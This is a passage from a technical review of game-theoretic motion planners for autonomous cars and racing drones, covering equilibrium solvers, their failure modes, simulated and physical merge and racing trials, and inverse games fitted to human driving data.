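Both solvers got worse as the horizon grew. On a complete track with a horizon of 1.5 seconds, Zhu and Borrelli's quadratic-programming method solved 814 of 1,000 problems and ALGAMES solved 618. The comparison depends on how well they reimplemented ALGAMES, but their own method's failures also clustered in the sharper bends.

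### Faster methods for linear-quadratic games

Much of the work on solver speed in 2025 and 2026 concerns linear-quadratic games with linear constraints. Their variational equilibria solve a variational inequality with $F(U) = MU + q$, where the matrix $M$ comes from the costs and the motion model. The basic algorithm, forward-backward splitting, is Di and Lamperski's method, which returns to the feasible set after each gradient step. Each step takes little computation, but the iterates can circle the solution, as in the blocking example.

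Rahimi Baghbadorani, Benenati and Grammatico (2025), in *A Douglas-Rachford Splitting for solving Monotone affine Variational Inequalities*, split the matrix $M$ into a symmetric part and a remainder. Each iteration solves a quadratic program with the symmetric part and a linear system with the remainder. In a two-variable example where forward-backward steps oscillate indefinitely, their method roughly halves the error at each iteration. They also tested it on 15 cars at an intersection without signals, where the controller solved a new game every 0.1 seconds, starting from the previous plan shifted by one step. The number of iterations fell as the cars approached their target speeds and distances, because near the target the shifted plan is already the exact solution.

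Rahimi Baghbadorani and Grammatico replaced this method with a Newton solver in 2026. The obstacle is the rule that a constraint's slack $a$ or its price $b$ must be zero, which has a corner where Newton's method needs a derivative. They write the rule as

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + \epsilon^2} - a - b = 0 ,$$

where $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ rounds off the corner. They also reduce the cost of each step. With $n$ inputs and $m$ constraints, it grows as $n^3 + mn^2$ instead of $(n + m)^3$, a large saving when constraints outnumber inputs. On the 15-car intersection and a platoon with a ten-step horizon, both with a new game every 0.1 seconds, the Newton solver needed fewer iterations and less time than either splitting method.

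In *Solving Monotone Linear-Quadratic Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems via Quadratic Programming*, Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026) turn the game into a single optimisation problem, even when it has no potential function. They optimise over the players' plans and the Lagrange multipliers together, minimising the sum of each constraint's multiplier times its slack, subject to the first-order conditions and the constraints. No term can be negative, and the sum is zero exactly at a variational equilibrium. Substituting the first-order conditions makes the sum a convex quadratic function, so standard software can minimise it.

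The method works for any monotone game, even one with several equilibria. After $k$ iterations, its guaranteed error is proportional to $1/k^2$. The corresponding rate is $1/\sqrt{k}$ for extragradient, a variant of forward-backward splitting that takes a trial step first. Reducing the guaranteed error by a factor of 100 therefore takes 10 times as many iterations with this method, compared with 10,000 times as many with extragradient.

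The solver in *A Parametric Active-Set Algorithm for Solving Monotone Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Bemporad and Tatarenko, 2026) starts from an easy game whose solution is zero and gradually changes it into the real one. The equilibrium moves in a straight line until a constraint becomes tight or a Lagrange multiplier falls to zero. The solver then updates its list of tight constraints and continues. If the game is strongly monotone and no two of these events coincide, the solver finds the exact equilibrium, or shows that no plan satisfies the constraints, after a finite number of updates. For 20 constraints and at least as many inputs, the proved worst-case limit is more than a million updates.

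This solver is part of *NashOpt*, a Python library for general games with shared constraints (Bemporad, 2025). For linear-quadratic games, the library can assign each constraint a variable that is 1 if the constraint may be tight and 0 if its Lagrange multiplier must be zero. A mixed-integer solver then finds a combination of these values that gives an equilibrium. Excluding that combination and solving again gives another equilibrium, if one exists, so a designer can list several. One receding-horizon test used a random system that did not represent cars, with three agents, six state variables and a ten-step horizon. Each solve took between 4 and 66 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 0.6 to 2.8 milliseconds for minimising the sum of the agents' objectives.

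These papers differ on which method is fastest. Rahimi Baghbadorani and colleagues found Douglas-Rachford splitting the best of six methods, including extragradient, on random problems with 100 variables and 20 constraints. Bemporad and Tatarenko used extragradient as their baseline because Douglas-Rachford splitting did worse in their experiments. The first group tested strongly monotone games, while the second allowed games that are only monotone, so a ranking from one set of problems may not carry over to another.

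### Solving the game before driving

In the one-step gap game with two cars, if neither car can correct more than 0.2, each car corrects a third of the error at equilibrium when the error is at most 0.6, and corrects 0.2 when it is larger. A controller can store this rule instead of solving the game on the road. For any strongly monotone linear-quadratic game with linear constraints, the open-loop plan is likewise a linear function of the initial state, plus a constant, within each of a finite number of regions. Each region corresponds to one set of tight constraints.

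In *The explicit game-theoretic linear quadratic regulator for constrained multi-agent systems*, Benenati and Belgioioso compute these regions in advance. Their algorithm starts with one set of tight constraints and explores neighbouring sets by adding or removing one constraint at a time. In the car, the controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and apply that region's formula.

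The tests covered 100 random games, each from 20 initial states. The slowest evaluation took about 0.0001 seconds with two state variables and 0.1 seconds with eight. The best iterative solver in the comparison, Zhu and Borrelli's, took about 100 seconds in the worst case, although it had to reach a residual of $10^{-6}$, far stricter than the tolerance in Zhu and Borrelli's own racing tests.

The preparation is the slow part. With eight state variables, the algorithm finished within 30 minutes for every game with a four-step horizon, for two thirds of those with seven steps, and for none with ten. A game with three cars, each described by four state variables, already has twelve.

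Benenati and Belgioioso also simulated an overtaking manoeuvre with two cars, using five state variables and a 0.1-second sampling time. The slowest evaluation took 12 milliseconds. To keep the constraints linear, they divided the manoeuvre into five phases, each with its own cost functions and safety constraint. A fixed rule switched between phases according to the distance between the cars, so the designers had decided in advance that the second car would overtake and on which side.

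### How solvers fail

Bad first guesses cause many of the failures in the ALGAMES merge test. The solver's first guess comes from a simulation that ignores all constraints, so a fast car can drive through a slower one ahead. Separating the two paths may require one car to leave the road at first, which the solver penalises heavily. Le Cleac'h and colleagues believe the solver then gets stuck with the cars overlapping. They suggest starting from several random guesses in parallel, or rejecting guesses in which the paths are badly entangled.

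Starting from the previous plan avoids most such guesses, but it tends to keep the earlier choice of who goes first, even after the traffic has changed.

Some solvers oscillate between guesses instead of converging. Le Cleac'h and colleagues saw iLQGames do this even after they added a term to damp its steps. ALGAMES did not oscillate in their tests, and they suggest that its multiplier updates prevent constraints from switching on and off repeatedly. In Zhu and Borrelli's tests on turns, their own quadratic-programming solver failed mostly by reaching its limit of 50 iterations, often while oscillating, whereas their version of ALGAMES diverged in 68% of its failures. When the quadratic-programming solver failed, its last plan usually still satisfied the constraints to within 0.001, so a car could use that plan as a fallback even though it is not an equilibrium.

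Newton's method also breaks down when equilibria are not isolated. Suppose two cars want only to match each other's speed, so both have the cost $(v_1 - v_2)^2$. Any common speed is an equilibrium, and the matrix in the Newton step,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

has no inverse. Le Cleac'h and colleagues handle this by penalising large steps, which amounts to adding a small number to the diagonal. From a guess of 20 and 24 m/s, the modified step leads to about 22 m/s for both cars. From 25 and 29 m/s it leads to 27. The solver converges either way, but the answer comes from the first guess and has nothing to do with what the drivers want.

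### From benchmarks to the road

In most of these tests, a solve counts as successful if the plan satisfies the first-order conditions and the constraints to within a tolerance. In non-convex problems, this does not guarantee an equilibrium. Bemporad recommends then computing each player's best response to the others' plans and checking that it matches the player's own plan. Collision constraints limit this check, because finding a car's true best response may require comparing different passing orders.

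The tests also assume that the game models the drivers correctly. If the merging car has the wrong cost function for the driver behind it, its forecast of that driver will be wrong however fast the solver is.

A solver's success rate on one problem is a poor guide to its success rate on another. ALGAMES solved 99.5% of the merges in its original test and 62% of the racing problems in Zhu and Borrelli's version. The merges all started close to one nominal situation on a straight road, while the racing problems covered a whole track and used a more complex car model.

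Even a high success rate may allow frequent failures on the road. If 0.5% of solves failed independently and the controller solved ten games per second, a failure would occur every 20 seconds on average. Failures would probably not be independent, since consecutive games are nearly identical. They could be rarer because each solve can start from a good plan, or they could come in runs when the traffic is difficult. A test on 1,000 separate merges can't show which would happen. Safety then depends on what the car does after a failed solve, which the solver benchmarks do not test.

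Rahimi Baghbadorani and Grammatico tested the effect of stopping a solver early by repeating the 15-car intersection test with a limit of ten iterations per time step. Under forward-backward splitting, the cars violated distance and speed limits, and under Douglas-Rachford splitting, two cars collided. With the Newton solver, all the cars stayed within the limits. The game and the cars were the same each time, so the inaccurate solution alone caused the collision. The test favours Newton's method somewhat, because ten Newton iterations can take longer than ten of the simpler forward-backward steps, and a real controller has a limit on time instead of iterations.

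## Closed-loop trials in simulation and on physical vehicles

In a closed-loop trial, the vehicles drive while their controllers keep re-planning, whereas a solver benchmark ends when the solver returns a plan. Researchers count merges, overtakes and collisions. The results depend on both the planner under test and whatever controls the other vehicles.

### Merging into dense traffic

Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested ALGAMES on a merge with one car on the ramp and three on the highway. The merging car could enter behind the first highway car, behind the second, or behind all three. They ran the merge for six seconds from each of 100 starting states, shifting each car by up to 2.5 metres along the road and 25 centimetres across it, and turning it by up to 3 degrees.

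The baseline was a predict-then-plan controller. It extrapolated the other cars in straight lines at constant speed and treated those lines as obstacles that nothing could move. The merging car finished in these places:

| Place of the merging car | Predict-then-plan | ALGAMES |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 3 runs | 16 runs |
| Third | 12 runs | 78 runs |
| Fourth, behind all the traffic | 85 runs | 6 runs |

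Both versions of the paper give ALGAMES a 96% success rate in the text, but the bars in the conference version by Le Cleac'h and colleagues add up to 94%. Both figures are far above the baseline's 15%.

Much of this gap could come from how the highway cars behaved. In the baseline runs, the three highway cars also used the baseline. They predicted that the merging car would continue in a straight line, so they had little reason to make room until it was already moving into their lane. In the ALGAMES runs, they apparently followed the plans the solver had computed for them, which included making room. Switching the planner therefore changed the behaviour of all four cars.

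The baseline car may have been right to wait. If the highway cars were going to hold their speed, a more accurate forecast would also have shown no gap. The baseline is weak mainly because it cannot represent how the highway cars would respond if the merging car started to move over. A stronger baseline would forecast their response to each path the merging car might take, without assuming that anyone plays an equilibrium.

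Two further sets of runs would have helped to separate the effects. In the first, an ALGAMES car would merge among highway cars that run the baseline. Its plan might rely on them making room, and it would have to abandon the merge late if they did not. In the second, a baseline car would merge among highway cars that run ALGAMES. It updates its forecast at every step, so it could move into a gap that opened if they slowed down. Without these runs, the trial shows that four cars that plan jointly merge much better than four that do not, but not how much one car gains by planning this way.

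### When every car runs the same planner

If all the cars solve the same game with the same costs, multipliers and first guess, they compute the same equilibrium, and the input that car 1 forecasts for car 2 is exactly the input that car 2 applies. The equilibrium assumption is then true by construction, so such a trial cannot reveal a wrong model of the other drivers. It can still reveal slow solves, sensitivity to noise, or plans that lead to a dead end.

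The gap example shows how much this can matter. Two cars again correct an error in the gap between them, solving the two-step game afresh at every step. A predict-then-plan car forecasts that the other car will do nothing, so it removes 0.6 of the error at each step by itself. A car that plans with the game removes only 0.364, because it expects the other to do as much. Car 1's total cost over the whole run depends on both planners:

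| Car 1's planner | Car 2 uses the game | Car 2 uses predict-then-plan | Car 2 does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 0.223 | 0.134 | 0.903 |
| Predict-then-plan | 0.362 | 0.417 | 0.619 |

When both cars use the same planner, the cost is 0.223 with the game and 0.417 with predict-then-plan, so the game appears to cut the cost nearly in half. But if car 2 does nothing, car 1's cost is 46% higher with the game than with predict-then-plan, because the game planner keeps leaving part of the work to car 2, which never does it. The predict-then-plan forecast happens to be correct in that case.

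Trials in which every car runs the same planner are the right test for a fleet under one operator, because those cars will share a solver. If a single automated car will drive among vehicles outside its operator's control, the trial has to give those vehicles different initial guesses, costs, equilibrium concepts or planners from its own.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues gave two merging cars very different first guesses. In about a third of 100 runs, the cars began with clearly different equilibria, but mismatches soon fell to 2 in 100. A mismatch can end, for example, when one equilibrium becomes impossible as the cars move, because it would require more acceleration than a car has or take it off the road.

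When the disagreement persisted, each car typically kept to its own solution instead of switching back and forth, so more time might not have resolved it. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest that a car should then estimate which equilibrium the other is following and adopt it, as the particle filter of Peters and colleagues does. The 2% measures mismatched plans, not collisions. The cars also agreed on everyone's cost functions, which drivers on a road would not.

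### Racing with matched and mismatched planners

Racing removes some of the uncertainty about drivers' cost functions. Rowold and colleagues point out that all racing drivers want to finish ahead, while road users have a wide range of goals that others often do not know. Racing is therefore a good setting for studying what happens when two cars share a goal but plan differently.

The test takes place on a straight track. The leading car starts at its top speed of 30 m/s, and the trailing car starts 50 metres behind at its own top speed of 40 m/s. Both start at random positions in one half of the track, with the trailing car closer to the wall, so the leading car can try to block it. The trailing car completes the overtake when it is 20 metres ahead. With a clear road and both cars at top speed, this would take about 7 seconds.

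Each car used one of three planners: an open-loop equilibrium, a feedback equilibrium, or predict-then-plan, which assumed the other car would drive straight at constant speed. All three were versions of iLQGames, and the predict-then-plan car used the same cost terms as the others. This baseline is therefore better matched than the one in the merging trial, although its forecast is just as crude. Rowold and colleagues ran 260 simulations for each of the nine pairings, then repeated them with the trailing car's collision weight multiplied by ten.

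They penalised collisions but did not forbid them. If two cars are $\Delta s$ apart along the track and $\Delta n$ apart across it, and $l$ and $w$ are a car's length and width, the penalty at each time step is

$$c\, e^{\,1 - (\Delta s / l)^2 - (\Delta n / w)^2} .$$

The collision penalty equals $c$ when the bumpers of two cars in line just touch, and only about $2.7c$ when the cars overlap completely. A planner can therefore choose a trajectory that collides if avoiding the collision would sacrifice enough progress or comfort.

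| Leading car | Trailing car | Collisions, equal weights | Collisions, tenfold weight | Mean overtaking time, equal weights | Mean overtaking time, tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan | Predict-then-plan | 10.77% | 12.74% | 8.20 s | 9.30 s |
| Predict-then-plan | Open-loop | 9.62% | 7.81% | 7.08 s | 7.32 s |
| Predict-then-plan | Feedback | 12.74% | 6.59% | 6.88 s | 7.40 s |
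| Open-loop | Predict-then-plan | 0.38% | 0.39% | 8.60 s | 10.90 s |
| Open-loop | Open-loop | 0.00% | 0.00% | 7.86 s | 8.67 s |
| Open-loop | Feedback | 10.55% | 0.39% | 7.20 s | 9.70 s |
| Feedback | Predict-then-plan | 0.39% | 6.72% | 8.81 s | 14.42 s |
| Feedback | Open-loop | 1.94% | 0.00% | 7.62 s | 10.94 s |
| Feedback | Feedback | 0.00% | 0.00% | 7.14 s | 11.28 s |

When both cars used the same equilibrium concept, they never collided in 260 runs, though the true collision rate could still be around 1%. This is the same-planner effect again. Rowold and colleagues also explain the result by noting that each car behaved as the other's equilibrium solution predicted.

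When the two cars used different concepts, the collision rate depended on which car used which. An open-loop leader and a feedback follower collided in 10.55% of runs, about as often as two predict-then-plan cars, while a feedback leader and an open-loop follower collided in 1.94%. The collisions with the feedback follower probably happen because it moves in close, expecting a reaction that the open-loop leader does not make in time. The feedback follower had a similar collision rate, 12.74%, with a predict-then-plan leader, which also did not react as the feedback game predicts.

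In these mismatched trials, both cars had the same goal, and each planner had the other car's cost function. The planners differed only in what they assumed about the other car's information. If this difference alone can raise the collision rate from zero to more than 10%, collision-free trials with identical planners are poor evidence of safety among other drivers.

The same table also contains the best evidence for planning with a game. When the follower used predict-then-plan, switching only the leader from predict-then-plan to an open-loop equilibrium reduced collisions from 28 in 260 runs to 1. The improvement occurred even though the leader wrongly assumed that the follower would play the equilibrium. Two predict-then-plan cars both swerve towards the outside because each predicts that the other will continue straight. An open-loop leader swerves less because it allows for the follower's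 own effort to avoid it.

With a predict-then-plan leader and equal weights, changing only the follower's planner to use either equilibrium made the follower overtake more than a second sooner on average, but the collision rate stayed close to 10%.

#### Blocking and the price of it

A tenfold collision weight makes the trailing car more cautious. A leading car that plans with a game accounts for this caution and can exploit it. In separate runs against a predict-then-plan follower, an open-loop leader made less room as the follower's weight rose, and hardly moved aside when the weight was 100 times its own. A predict-then-plan leader drove the same path whatever the follower's weight, because its calculation does not include the follower's costs.

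The leaders also defended differently under the two equilibrium concepts. In an example with the tenfold weight, the open-loop leader moved slightly aside and let the predict-then-plan car past. From a similar start, the feedback leader moved across and blocked the follower, forcing it to slow down. Each car's cost included a term for the rival's progress at the end of the horizon. As expected from the theory, this term produced blocking only under feedback.

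Blocking increased the mean overtaking time to 14.42 seconds. For most starting positions, the follower still overtook in about 8 seconds, but in a sizeable minority the leader held it up for much longer.

Blocking also made the race more dangerous. With a feedback leader and a predict-then-plan follower, the collision rate rose from 0.39% to 6.72% when the follower became more cautious. The leader apparently relied on the follower to avoid it, while the follower predicted that the leader would keep going straight and detected the block too late. Rowold and colleagues conclude that collisions fall as the follower becomes more cautious, but in their results the rate fell in only four of the nine pairings. The sharpest fall, from 10.55% to 0.39%, was for an open-loop leader with a feedback follower. The rate rose for a feedback leader with a predict-then-plan follower and for two predict-then-plan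 cars, and it stayed at or near zero in the other three pairings.

On a public road, an automated car that plans this way would try to take advantage of other drivers' caution. If the car overestimates how much they will do to avoid a collision, or how early they will notice it moving across, its own plan creates the danger.

The solver sometimes failed to converge during these races. Rowold and colleagues compare this to a driver who expects the leader to block on the right, decides to pass on the left, expects the leader to foresee that, and so on in a circle. They stopped the iterations early and used the latest paths, and the solver recovered within a few planning steps.

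#### More ways to disagree

Other mismatches are possible, such as two cars that both plan as leaders. In *Does Bilevel Optimization Result in More Competitive Racing Behavior?*, Cinar and Laine (2024) let each of two cars race as a Nash player, a Stackelberg leader, a Stackelberg follower, or a single-player planner that forecasts constant velocity, which gives 16 pairings. Each car is given the other's position and speed but not its solution concept, and in 12 of the pairings the two cars make conflicting assumptions about the game.

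Their race is more complex than the straight-track test. The track has bends, and collision avoidance is a hard constraint. The car behind bears most of the responsibility for avoiding a collision, and this responsibility shifts smoothly between the cars as they draw level. A car in the other's slipstream can accelerate harder. Each car's cost function depends on its rival only through the difference in their speeds along the track.

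Cinar and Laine found that the choice of strategy significantly affects both competitive performance and safety. They also note that blocking emerges naturally when one car plans as the leader, but that in Nash play a designer would have to choose the costs specially to produce it. This matches the straight-track result, where the open-loop Nash planner did not block even though its cost function gave it a reason to.

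### The same race under three sets of rules

Blocking depends on the rules of the game as well as on what the cars assume about each other. Liniger and Lygeros compared three games for two miniature race cars. Only the car behind has to avoid collisions in the sequential game, while both cars do in the cooperative game. The blocking game adds a reward for being ahead at the end of the horizon.

The simulations ran each game from 500 random starting positions, with the cars up to 20 centimetres apart, on a model of an 18-metre track. A race lasted 40 seconds, or about four laps. The cars were identical, but one had an aggressive driving style and the other a cautious one that braked earlier for bends and left them faster. The controller solved a new game every 0.02 seconds of simulated time.

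| | Sequential | Cooperative | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes in 500 races | 113 | 857 | 414 |
| Races with at least one overtake | 106 | 309 | 220 |
| Races in which the car that started ahead finished ahead | 384 | 292 | 329 |
| Races won by the aggressive car | 156 | 412 | 307 |
| Reported collision probability | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.53% |

The front car was hardest to pass in the sequential game, where it ignored the car behind completely. Ignoring the car behind blocked overtaking more effectively than rewarding the front car for staying ahead. Liniger and Lygeros report that it also led to more and deeper collisions, although the difference in the overall collision rate is small.

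The winner depended largely on whether the front car had to help avoid collisions. The aggressive car won 31% of races in the sequential game, where the front car did not have to help, and 82% in the cooperative game, with both cars unchanged. Nearly every overtake needs some help from the car in front, and the aggressive car needed that help more than its opponent did. It made only 4 of the 113 overtakes in the sequential game.

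The sequential and cooperative games have the same solution whenever the rear car can avoid the front car's preferred path. The large difference in overtaking therefore comes from the moments when the rear car cannot avoid that path, which are also when a wrong assumption about the other driver would be most dangerous.

The collision probabilities are probably shares of time steps, which would mean that the cars overlapped for about 0.2 seconds of an average race. They cannot be shares of the 500 races, because 0.54% of 500 is 2.7, which is not a whole number. A reader who took 0.5% as the chance of a collision per race could badly underestimate how often the cars touched.

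These results are less informative about open-loop Nash planning than their frequent citation in that literature suggests, because the cars played Stackelberg equilibria with the front car as leader. The difference matters in the blocking game, where Liniger and Lygeros show that the Stackelberg solution is a block whenever one exists, while a Nash equilibrium blocks only in particular cases.

The cars also told each other which paths they could take, and each played its part of the equilibrium honestly. Liniger and Lygeros acknowledge that in the blocking game the leader could gain by being untruthful. Because both cars knew the game and the possible paths, the same-planner confound applies here too, even though their driving styles differed. When both cars had the same driving style, there were far fewer overtakes. A trial with identical cars and planners can thus make traffic look calmer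 than it would be with a mixture of drivers.

None of the races took place on the physical track. In the cooperative game, checking the possible pairs of paths for collisions took 0.34 seconds on average and 110 seconds at worst, but the controller needed an answer every 0.02 seconds. In the sequential game, the same check averaged about a millisecond, and the game was nearly fast enough for the controller.

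Half a second of planning is also very short for a race of several laps. A half-second game cannot represent, for instance, a driver's choice to let a rival past before a bend in order to retake the lead after it. *α-RACER* (2024) criticises receding-horizon open-loop planners for neglecting long-term strategy, and develops a racing policy that approximates a Nash equilibrium over a longer period.

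### Drones that expect a block

In *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (2018), Spica, Falanga and colleagues describe a planner based on iterated best response, which runs a fixed number of rounds so that it always finishes in time. They raced it against opponents that did not use it.

An ordinary open-loop planner has no reason to block, so they gave it one. Drone $i$ maximises

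$$s_i(U^i) - \alpha\, s_j^*(U^i) ,$$

where $s_i$ is its own progress along the track, $s_j^*$ is the greatest progress the rival could make in response to drone $i$'s path, and $\alpha$ sets the level of aggression. The planner estimates the second term from the rival's multiplier on the collision constraint, which measures how much progress the rival loses when the constraint tightens. If the drones are far apart, the multiplier is zero and the planner simply flies as fast as it can. When they are close, getting in the rival's way becomes worthwhile.

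Spica and colleagues prove that the solution can still satisfy the first-order conditions for an open-loop Nash equilibrium of the original race if the search converges, the drones share the same collision constraint and $\alpha$ is small enough. In the proof, the extra term changes only each drone's multiplier on the shared constraint. In effect, the term steers the search towards the generalized equilibria that favour the planning drone. An open-loop planner can therefore block if it is designed to select equilibria that favour its own drone.

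The simulations compared three drone controllers: the game planner, a predict-then-plan controller that assumed the rival would fly straight along the track at top speed, and a purely reactive method for avoiding collisions. There were 900 races, with 150 starting positions for each of six pairings. The slower drone, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, started in front of one that could reach 0.6 m/s, and each race ended after one loop.

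The reactive drones lost every race, even when they were faster or had started in front. They did not look ahead and so did not cut the corners, which makes them a poor test of strategy. The races between the game planner and predict-then-plan are more informative:

- With the game planner in the slower drone, it kept its lead in the vast majority of races, often by moving sideways into the faster drone's path.
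- With the game planner in the faster drone, it got past in only about 30% of races.

Spica and colleagues attribute the low overtaking rate to the planner's wrong model of its rival. The planner modeled the slower drone as one that also ran the game planner and would try to block, so it took a wide, overly cautious path around a block that the predict-then-plan drone could not plan. The error lost time but did not reduce safety. It shows that an equilibrium planner can be too cautious as well as too aggressive when the other side does not play the equilibrium.

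The experiment did not include races between two predict-then-plan drones, so there is no benchmark for the 30%. The game planner might have been better or worse at overtaking than the simpler controller in the same position. Its advantage in defence also lacks a benchmark, although the paths show it blocking. Against the reactive drones, the game planner won by a slightly larger average margin than predict-then-plan, and its margins varied much less, especially when it was defending.

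### Tests with physical vehicles

Spica and colleagues also flew two real quadrotors, each weighing about 900 grams. Each drone tracked a coloured ball on the other with its own camera and got its own position from a motion-capture system. The planners ran on a ground computer that communicated with the drones by Wi-Fi. The test therefore included real delays and errors in estimating the rival's position, which a simulation with perfect positions would lack.

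In the flight test, both drones ran the game planner, and the course, a rounded square with sides of 2.3 metres, was too small for them to overtake. The test showed that the system could re-plan and track a rival in real time, but not whether the planner wins more races on hardware.

The planners did not match in one respect, because each assumed that the other drone could fly at only 0.3 m/s, when both could fly at 0.6 m/s. The drone in front mostly followed the track as if it were alone, since its planner treated the one behind as too slow to matter. The drone behind planned to overtake and sometimes predicted that the front drone would move across to block it. Each therefore relied on a forecast that the other's plan contradicted. The lack of space kept this disagreement from affecting the outcome.

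Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the drone method to cars in *Game Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Competitive Scenarios*. Unlike a drone, which can change direction almost freely, a car cannot move sideways, so their planner adds steering geometry and limits on curvature and acceleration. It also includes a term for how much the other car will yield to avoid a collision.

The planner was tested in three settings: detailed simulations, races between two real scale-model cars, and races between a real full-size car and a simulated one. It significantly outperformed a predict-then-plan baseline in all three, and the cars blocked, feinted and overtook when they had the chance.

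Of these settings, only the scale-model races had two physical cars that could touch. In the full-size races, the steering, tyres and computation were real, but the opponent existed only in software, so the researchers could test aggressive moves without risking a second car. They also avoided two hard problems, because sensors did not have to detect the opponent and a mistake in forecasting its motion did not cause a crash. Leung and colleagues tested their safety layer with a similar arrangement, but a person steered the virtual car with a joystick, which added the human reactions that a programmed opponent lacks.

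More recent racing planners handle more cars and explicit rules. *SGTP* (2026) presents a planner that chooses among sampled paths in real time in races with several vehicles. With a cost function that accounts for the other cars, the planner produced blocking, wheel-to-wheel contests and overtaking. These results show that it can generate a range of competitive behaviour, which is a weaker finding than a higher win rate or a lower collision rate against a strong opponent.

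In a thesis on full-scale autonomous racing, Prignoli adds the rules of the sport to the game, so that a car can account for what its opponent is not allowed to do. In simulations and experiments, the cars drove competitively and stayed within the rules. Such rules could reduce one source of mismatch, because they specify which car must give way, so neither car has to infer this from the other's costs. Liniger and Lygeros's races suggest that the effect could be large, since the number of overtakes changed more than sevenfold depending on whether one car or both had to avoid collisions.

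Racing results apply only partly to ordinary traffic, because blocking a faster car counts as success in a race but creates a hazard on a motorway. Drivers' goals are also much easier to guess in a race.

The trials are also limited by their choice of opponents. Le Cleac'h, Rowold, Liniger, Spica and their colleagues all used opponents whose planners they had written themselves, and most of these either solved the same game or extrapolated at constant speed. Real drivers are probably somewhere in between, reacting to other cars but not as an equilibrium with the planner's own cost function predicts. A more realistic test would put a single game-planning car among simulated drivers whose responses come from recorded traffic, and compare it with a predict-then-plan car that has a good learned forecaster. The simulated drivers would be the same in both sets of runs, so that any difference comes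 from the car being tested.

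## Evidence from human driving

The trials so far used simulated opponents, so they do not show whether people drive as an open-loop Nash equilibrium predicts. With suitable cost functions, an equilibrium might fit recorded paths. It might also predict new ones, which is harder. Neither result would show that drivers choose their manoeuvres by comparing whole plans, as the players in the game do, but a controller needs only good predictions.

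### From recorded paths back to costs

An ordinary solver starts from the drivers' costs and computes their paths. An inverse game starts from the paths and looks for the costs:

1. Record the cars' positions $y_0, \dots, y_N$. Some may be noisy or missing.
2. Write each driver's cost as a weighted sum of features, $J^i = \sum_j w_j^i h_j^i$. One feature might be squared acceleration, and another the squared difference from a preferred speed. The weights $w_j^i \ge 0$ are unknown.
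3. Assume that the drivers played an open-loop Nash equilibrium, so that every driver's KKT conditions hold.
4. Search for the weights and plans that come closest to the recording:

$$\min_{w,\,U} \; \sum_k \lVert y_k - \hat{y}_k(U) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j w_j^i \nabla_{U^i} h_j^i + (\nabla_{U^i} C)^{\top} \lambda^i = 0 \;\text{ for every } i ,$$

along with the remaining KKT conditions. Here $\hat{y}_k(U)$ stands for the positions that the plans imply at step $k$. The weights also need a fixed scale, such as a sum of one. Otherwise the search could set them all to zero, and every feasible path would pass as an equilibrium.

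*Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) addresses this problem for open-loop games. People do not optimise exactly, so *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) replaces the exact equilibrium with a probabilistic one for boundedly rational players, in which plans that serve a player's objective poorly are unlikely but still possible.

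The third step is the analyst's choice. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give separate methods for open-loop Nash, feedback Nash and Pareto-efficient play, in which no player can gain without another losing. They demonstrate the methods on simulated games.

### One path, several explanations

Suppose a camera records the ramp merge in which the main-lane car drops back $a = 4$ metres and the merging car gains $b = 2$ metres. Let the drivers' costs be $\alpha a^2$ and $\beta b^2$. If the spacing constraint has the same Lagrange multiplier for both drivers, then $4\alpha = 2\beta$, so the merging driver's weight is twice the other's, though the overall scale remains unknown. If the multipliers may differ, any split of the 6 metres within the engine's limit is a generalized Nash equilibrium for every pair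 of positive weights, so the recording can't show how much either driver minds making room.

The wrong solution concept can also fit perfectly. Suppose two drivers play the feedback equilibrium of the two-step gap game, with first corrections of $11/31$ and second corrections of $3/31$. An analyst assumes open-loop play but lets the first squared error have a weight $q$. The condition for the first correction becomes

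$$\tfrac{11}{31} = q \cdot \tfrac{9}{31} + \tfrac{3}{31} ,$$

so $q = 8/9$, and the open-loop model reproduces the path exactly. It does so from any starting error. It even matches the drivers' response to a disturbance after the first step, provided that the model's players solve the remaining one-step game again. No recording of this pair could reveal the mistake.

The inferred weight of $8/9$ gives wrong predictions when one of these drivers meets someone new. If the driver knew that the other car would do nothing, they would correct 0.600 of the error at the first step, but the inferred weight gives 0.581. The discrepancy arises because the weight was inferred from behavior that depended on the help the driver expected from the old partner.

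*Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) reports a similar problem in larger games, where costs learned under an open-loop assumption generalised less well than those learned under a feedback assumption. The players in that test followed a feedback equilibrium, so the result shows that the assumption matters but doesn't show that human drivers use feedback strategies.

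Limited reasoning can also produce the same behavior as a Nash equilibrium. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes level-k models, in which a level-0 driver follows a simple rule such as holding speed, a level-1 driver responds optimally to level 0, and a level-2 driver responds optimally to level 1. A predict-then-plan car with a constant-speed forecast is a level-1 driver. In a one-step gap game, two level-2 drivers each correct a quarter of the error, as do two Nash players who put twice as much weight on effort.

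### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how much weight people give to others' outcomes. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving games. If $r_1$ is a driver's own reward and $r_2$ the other driver's, the first driver maximises

$$g_1 = r_1 \cos\varphi + r_2 \sin\varphi .$$

An angle of 0° describes an egoistic driver, 45° a prosocial driver who weights both rewards equally, and 90° a pure altruist. A driver at −45° is competitive and values the other's losses.

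Each driver in the model chooses the whole input sequence that is best given the others' sequences, so the solution is an open-loop Nash equilibrium. The car estimates the other drivers' angles by predicting a path for each candidate angle and comparing it with the observed path. It then solves the game, applies the first input of its own sequence, and repeats the process.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges from NGSIM, a public set of US traffic recordings. In their baseline, each car treated the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes, and planned around them. The last column below gives the square roots of the squared errors, to show the typical distances.

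| Model | Squared position error, relative to baseline | Reduction in root-mean-square distance |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive baseline | 1.000 | – |
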